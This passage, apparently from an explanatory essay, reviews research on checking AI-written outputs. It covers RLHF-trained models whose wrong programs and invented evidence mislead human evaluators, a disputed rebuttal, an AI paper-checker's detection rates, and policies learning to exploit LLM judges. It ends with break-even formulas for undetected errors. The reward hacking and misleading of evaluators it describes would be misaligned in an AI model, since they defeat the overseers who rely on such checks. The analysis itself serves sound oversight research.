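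None of the four errors was an unsupported causal claim. A program could compare 1,844 with 2,000, and the missing filter resembles the errors of meaning that code found in financial answers. The experiment therefore reveals little about errors that only a careful reader can find. Its ratings also measure how accurate the statements seemed, so they can't serve as detection rates in the break-even rule.

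### Evaluators before and after training

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) provides the main evidence that training itself makes errors harder to catch. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rewards a model for outputs that people are likely to approve of, usually by using a separate reward model. The researchers trained small models of that period on two tasks and had people judge the outputs without knowing which came from the trained model.

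In the first task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes per question. In the second task, the model wrote a program, and ten computing and engineering students had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct. They could write and run their own tests.

The programming reward is more relevant here because it was a partial verifier. Evaluators in a pilot study had relied on a few simple tests, so Wen and colleagues imitated them by rewarding any program that passed the benchmark's two easiest tests, out of an average of 34 per problem.

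| Task and reward | Wrong verdicts, all outputs | Wrong outputs accepted | Wrong outputs not accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model for this task | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 59.0% → 34.9% |
| Questions, general reward model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 53.3% → 29.8% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% | 70.4% → 52.1% |

The last column is the detection rate, calculated from the column before it. It slightly overstates detection because an evaluator who answered "unsure" counted as not accepting the output. Both columns cover only questions that the model got wrong before and after training, so the decline in detection is separate from any change in the number of errors. The break-even rule depends on this distinction.

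The wrong programs from the trained model often passed every test the evaluators wrote, while those from the untrained model typically failed the first test. The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow. On one problem, the evaluator missed the error in the trained model's program, which passed 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, but caught the error in the untrained model's program, which passed 58.3%. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so a lack of effort doesn't explain the missed errors.

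For comparison, the researchers trained the model with the full set of tests as its reward. The model then wrote more correct programs, and evaluators' acceptance of wrong ones rose much less than under the two-test reward. This suggests that the gaps in the partial verifier caused most of the decline in detection. However, the comparison covers only 160 of the original 250 problems, and the statistical evidence from the ten programming evaluators was already marginal (p = 0.049).

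Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later cast doubt on the whole experiment in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They reviewed the code and reported major bugs that made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. When they corrected the problems in one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. They don't dispute the general argument that optimizing for human approval gives a model an incentive to mislead people.

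The original paper lists the inputs to the task-specific reward model as the question, the answer options, and the model's answer and argument, but not the passage. Without the passage, a reward model can't tell a real quotation from an invented one, so it's unsurprising that the policy learned to invent convincing evidence.

The programming result may be more useful for understanding partly checked outputs. Two easy tests imitate human feedback poorly, but they are an ordinary partial verifier, and such verifiers are interesting partly because they are easy to exploit. A bug in the training could still have distorted the figures. The 18-point drop in detection is better treated as a possibility to plan for than as an established effect until someone repeats the experiment with corrected code and newer models.

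### A model judge looking for planted errors

*To Err Is Human* (2025) describes an AI checker that looks for mistakes in published AI papers. The checker found 60.0% of 90 planted errors. Its detection rate was 66.7% for errors in formulas, 61.9% for those in tables and figures, 55.9% for those in the text, and 53.8% for those in cross-references. It also flagged 316 possible mistakes in 60 unaltered papers, and researchers confirmed 263 of them (83.2%).

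The model found a smaller share of the errors in prose than in formulas, which fits the concern about unchecked parts. But the difference is only 11 points, and with 90 errors spread over four categories, it could easily be due to chance. The model's detection rate was lowest for cross-references, which a program can often check, so whether code could check something doesn't seem to determine how well a model finds errors in it.

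Planted errors may also be easier to find than errors that training produces. Wen and colleagues tested a *probe*, a classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to detect wrong programs. An earlier version had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers deliberately trained to write flawed code. Wen and colleagues' probe did little better than guessing on the model from their own experiment.

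### Judges that a policy trains against

Developers usually choose a judge by testing its accuracy on ordinary outputs. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, studied whether that accuracy predicts how well the judge resists exploitation when a model is trained against it. They trained a small model on mathematics problems with a judge supplying the only reward, while a hidden program checked the answers. Across seven judges and 36 main runs, the model learned to exploit the judge in 12 runs.

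A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers was a poor guide to whether the policy would exploit it. One judge was correct on about 98% of ordinary answers and another on about 93%, but on hard problems the policy exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs and the less accurate one in only one. The more accurate judge happened to be much worse at rejecting a few unusual types of wrong answer. These were so rare among ordinary answers that they hardly affected its score.

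To predict which type of wrong answer the policy would exploit first, Lyu and colleagues multiplied how often the untrained policy wrote each type by how often the judge accepted it. In all 12 runs, the policy first exploited the type with the highest product. The judge's acceptance rate alone predicted the first exploited type in only 6 runs.

An invented example shows how this might apply to the checkout report. Suppose 20% of the policy's reports contain an unsupported causal claim, and the judge accepts 60% of those. Another 1% contain a stranger fault that the judge always accepts. If the policy writes 256 reports per training step, about 31 reports with the causal claim earn reward, compared with fewer than 3 with the stranger fault. At first, the judge's moderate weakness for a common mistake would matter more than its worst weakness. Even so, the causal claims would tend to spread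 only if the judge accepted reports containing them more often than the policy's other reports, because GRPO rewards answers relative to their group.

The policy exploited judges only on problems it could rarely solve. When few answers in a group earn reward, each wrong answer the judge accepts influences training more, about 2.6 times as much as on the easy problems. Good interpretation may be similarly rare in an untrained model's reports, which would make a faulty judge of interpretation riskier than a faulty judge of formatting.

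The experiment was narrow. The problems all had whole-number answers, and the untrained policy almost never produced the wrong answers in question. The researchers had to add examples to its earlier training data, and without them the policy exploited nothing within 300 steps. A judge's accuracy can also still be informative. In the medical and science experiments described earlier, the judge that agreed more often with the reference panel also gave much less wrong credit during training. A low score on ordinary outputs is a good reason to reject a judge, though a high score doesn't show that the judge will stay accurate once a policy trains against it.

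### Plots as a check on interpretation

A developer can give the judge a narrower question instead of improving the judge itself. Fu, Huang and colleagues (2026) do this in *Do the Numbers Match the Plot?* with EDAgent, a system that explores a dataset and writes a report. EDAgent first runs code to calculate the statistics. For each important finding, it names something that could make the interpretation too broad, such as an extreme value or a very small subgroup, and draws a plot to look for it. A language model, GPT-5.1, then compares the plot with the finding and decides whether to keep, qualify or reconsider the interpretation.

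In one dataset, the correlation between a car's horsepower and its sales was −0.34, which suggests that more powerful cars sell less. In the plot, the Dodge Viper was far from the other cars, with about 450 horsepower and low sales. The other cars showed no pattern as clear. EDAgent kept the correlation but warned that it might depend on this one car.

For the checkout report, a plot of new and returning customers on each page could expose the fault in the word "raised". The plot would make the interpretation easier to check, but the interpretation would stay in the judged part, because a model decides what to plot and what the plot means. In some cases code could do the last step, for example by recalculating the correlation without the Viper. EDAgent can't do that because its plots never lead to a new calculation.

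Fu and colleagues didn't measure error detection, plant any errors, or compare EDAgent with another complete system. GPT-5.1 scored 87 of EDAgent's reports on six qualities, even though it had helped write them. It gave 93.1% of the reports the top mark for linking statistics to plots, but only 52.9% the top mark for important caveats. The researchers note that a report can explain its plots well and still omit a problem that the system didn't examine. The eleven unreported metrics in the checkout analysis are one such problem, because no plot of the purchase data would reveal them.

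### The break-even rule with measured rates

The break-even threshold for the relocation rate *r*, (1 − *c*)/(1 − *u*), is 0.333/0.441, or 0.76, using the AI checker's rates for formulas and text. It rises to 0.86 if the checker's rate for tables and figures replaces its rate for formulas. If these rates applied to the checkout reports, training would have to add at least 76 misreadings per hundred repaired calculations before it increased the number of errors that the checker missed. The invented rates used earlier gave a much lower threshold of 0.5 because they were based on the assumption that readers catch few misreadings.

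The thresholds fall sharply if training also lowers detection, because readers then miss more of the errors that were there from the start. Let *U* be the number of unchecked errors before training, and let *u*₀ and *u*₁ be the rates at which readers catch them before and after. If *c* stays the same, undetected error falls only if

*r* < [(1 − *c*) − (*U*/*R*)(*u*₀ − *u*₁)] / (1 − *u*₁).

The table applies this to the invented checkout reports. In that example, training removed 160 calculation errors, readers caught 60% of such errors, and the untrained model made 150 interpretation errors. The rates for unchecked errors come from Wen and colleagues.

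| Source of the detection rates | Threshold if detection stays at its starting rate | Threshold if detection falls as measured |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model for this task | 0.98 | 0.27 |
| Questions, general reward model | 0.86 | 0.26 |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 1.35 | 0.48 |

Readers may miss more errors even if none move to the unchecked parts. With the rates from the first row and no relocation, the number of unnoticed misreadings rises from about 62 to 98. If readers catch only 60% of calculation errors, the drop in unnoticed calculation errors outweighs this increase. But if the shop also runs its recalculation check on every finished report and so catches 95%, training removes only 8 calculation errors that would have gone unnoticed, and the total number of undetected errors rises by about 28.

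All of this depends on the disputed experiment. If corrected training didn't lower detection, the left-hand thresholds would apply, and readers would miss fewer errors even with moderate relocation.

None of the measured rates comes from a model trained with both a check and a judge, so they are only a rough guide to how often people would catch errors from such a model. A hybrid reward could lower detection further if readers and the judge both favor the same features, such as confident prose. It could also raise detection if the judge rewards stating the evidence for each claim, though the experiment with citations tested that only for errors already marked in red.

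A lower detection rate doesn't always mean that readers miss more errors, either. Suppose a model makes 100 misreadings, of which readers catch 60, and the judge used in the reward catches the same 60. If training removes those 60, the readers' detection rate drops from 60% to zero, but they still miss the same 40 misreadings. A developer can recognize this composition effect only by counting the errors as well as measuring the rate.

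The same example shows why the judge that supplied the reward is a bad choice for estimating *u*. It would find no misreadings in the trained model's reports, and a developer who relied on it would conclude that none were left.
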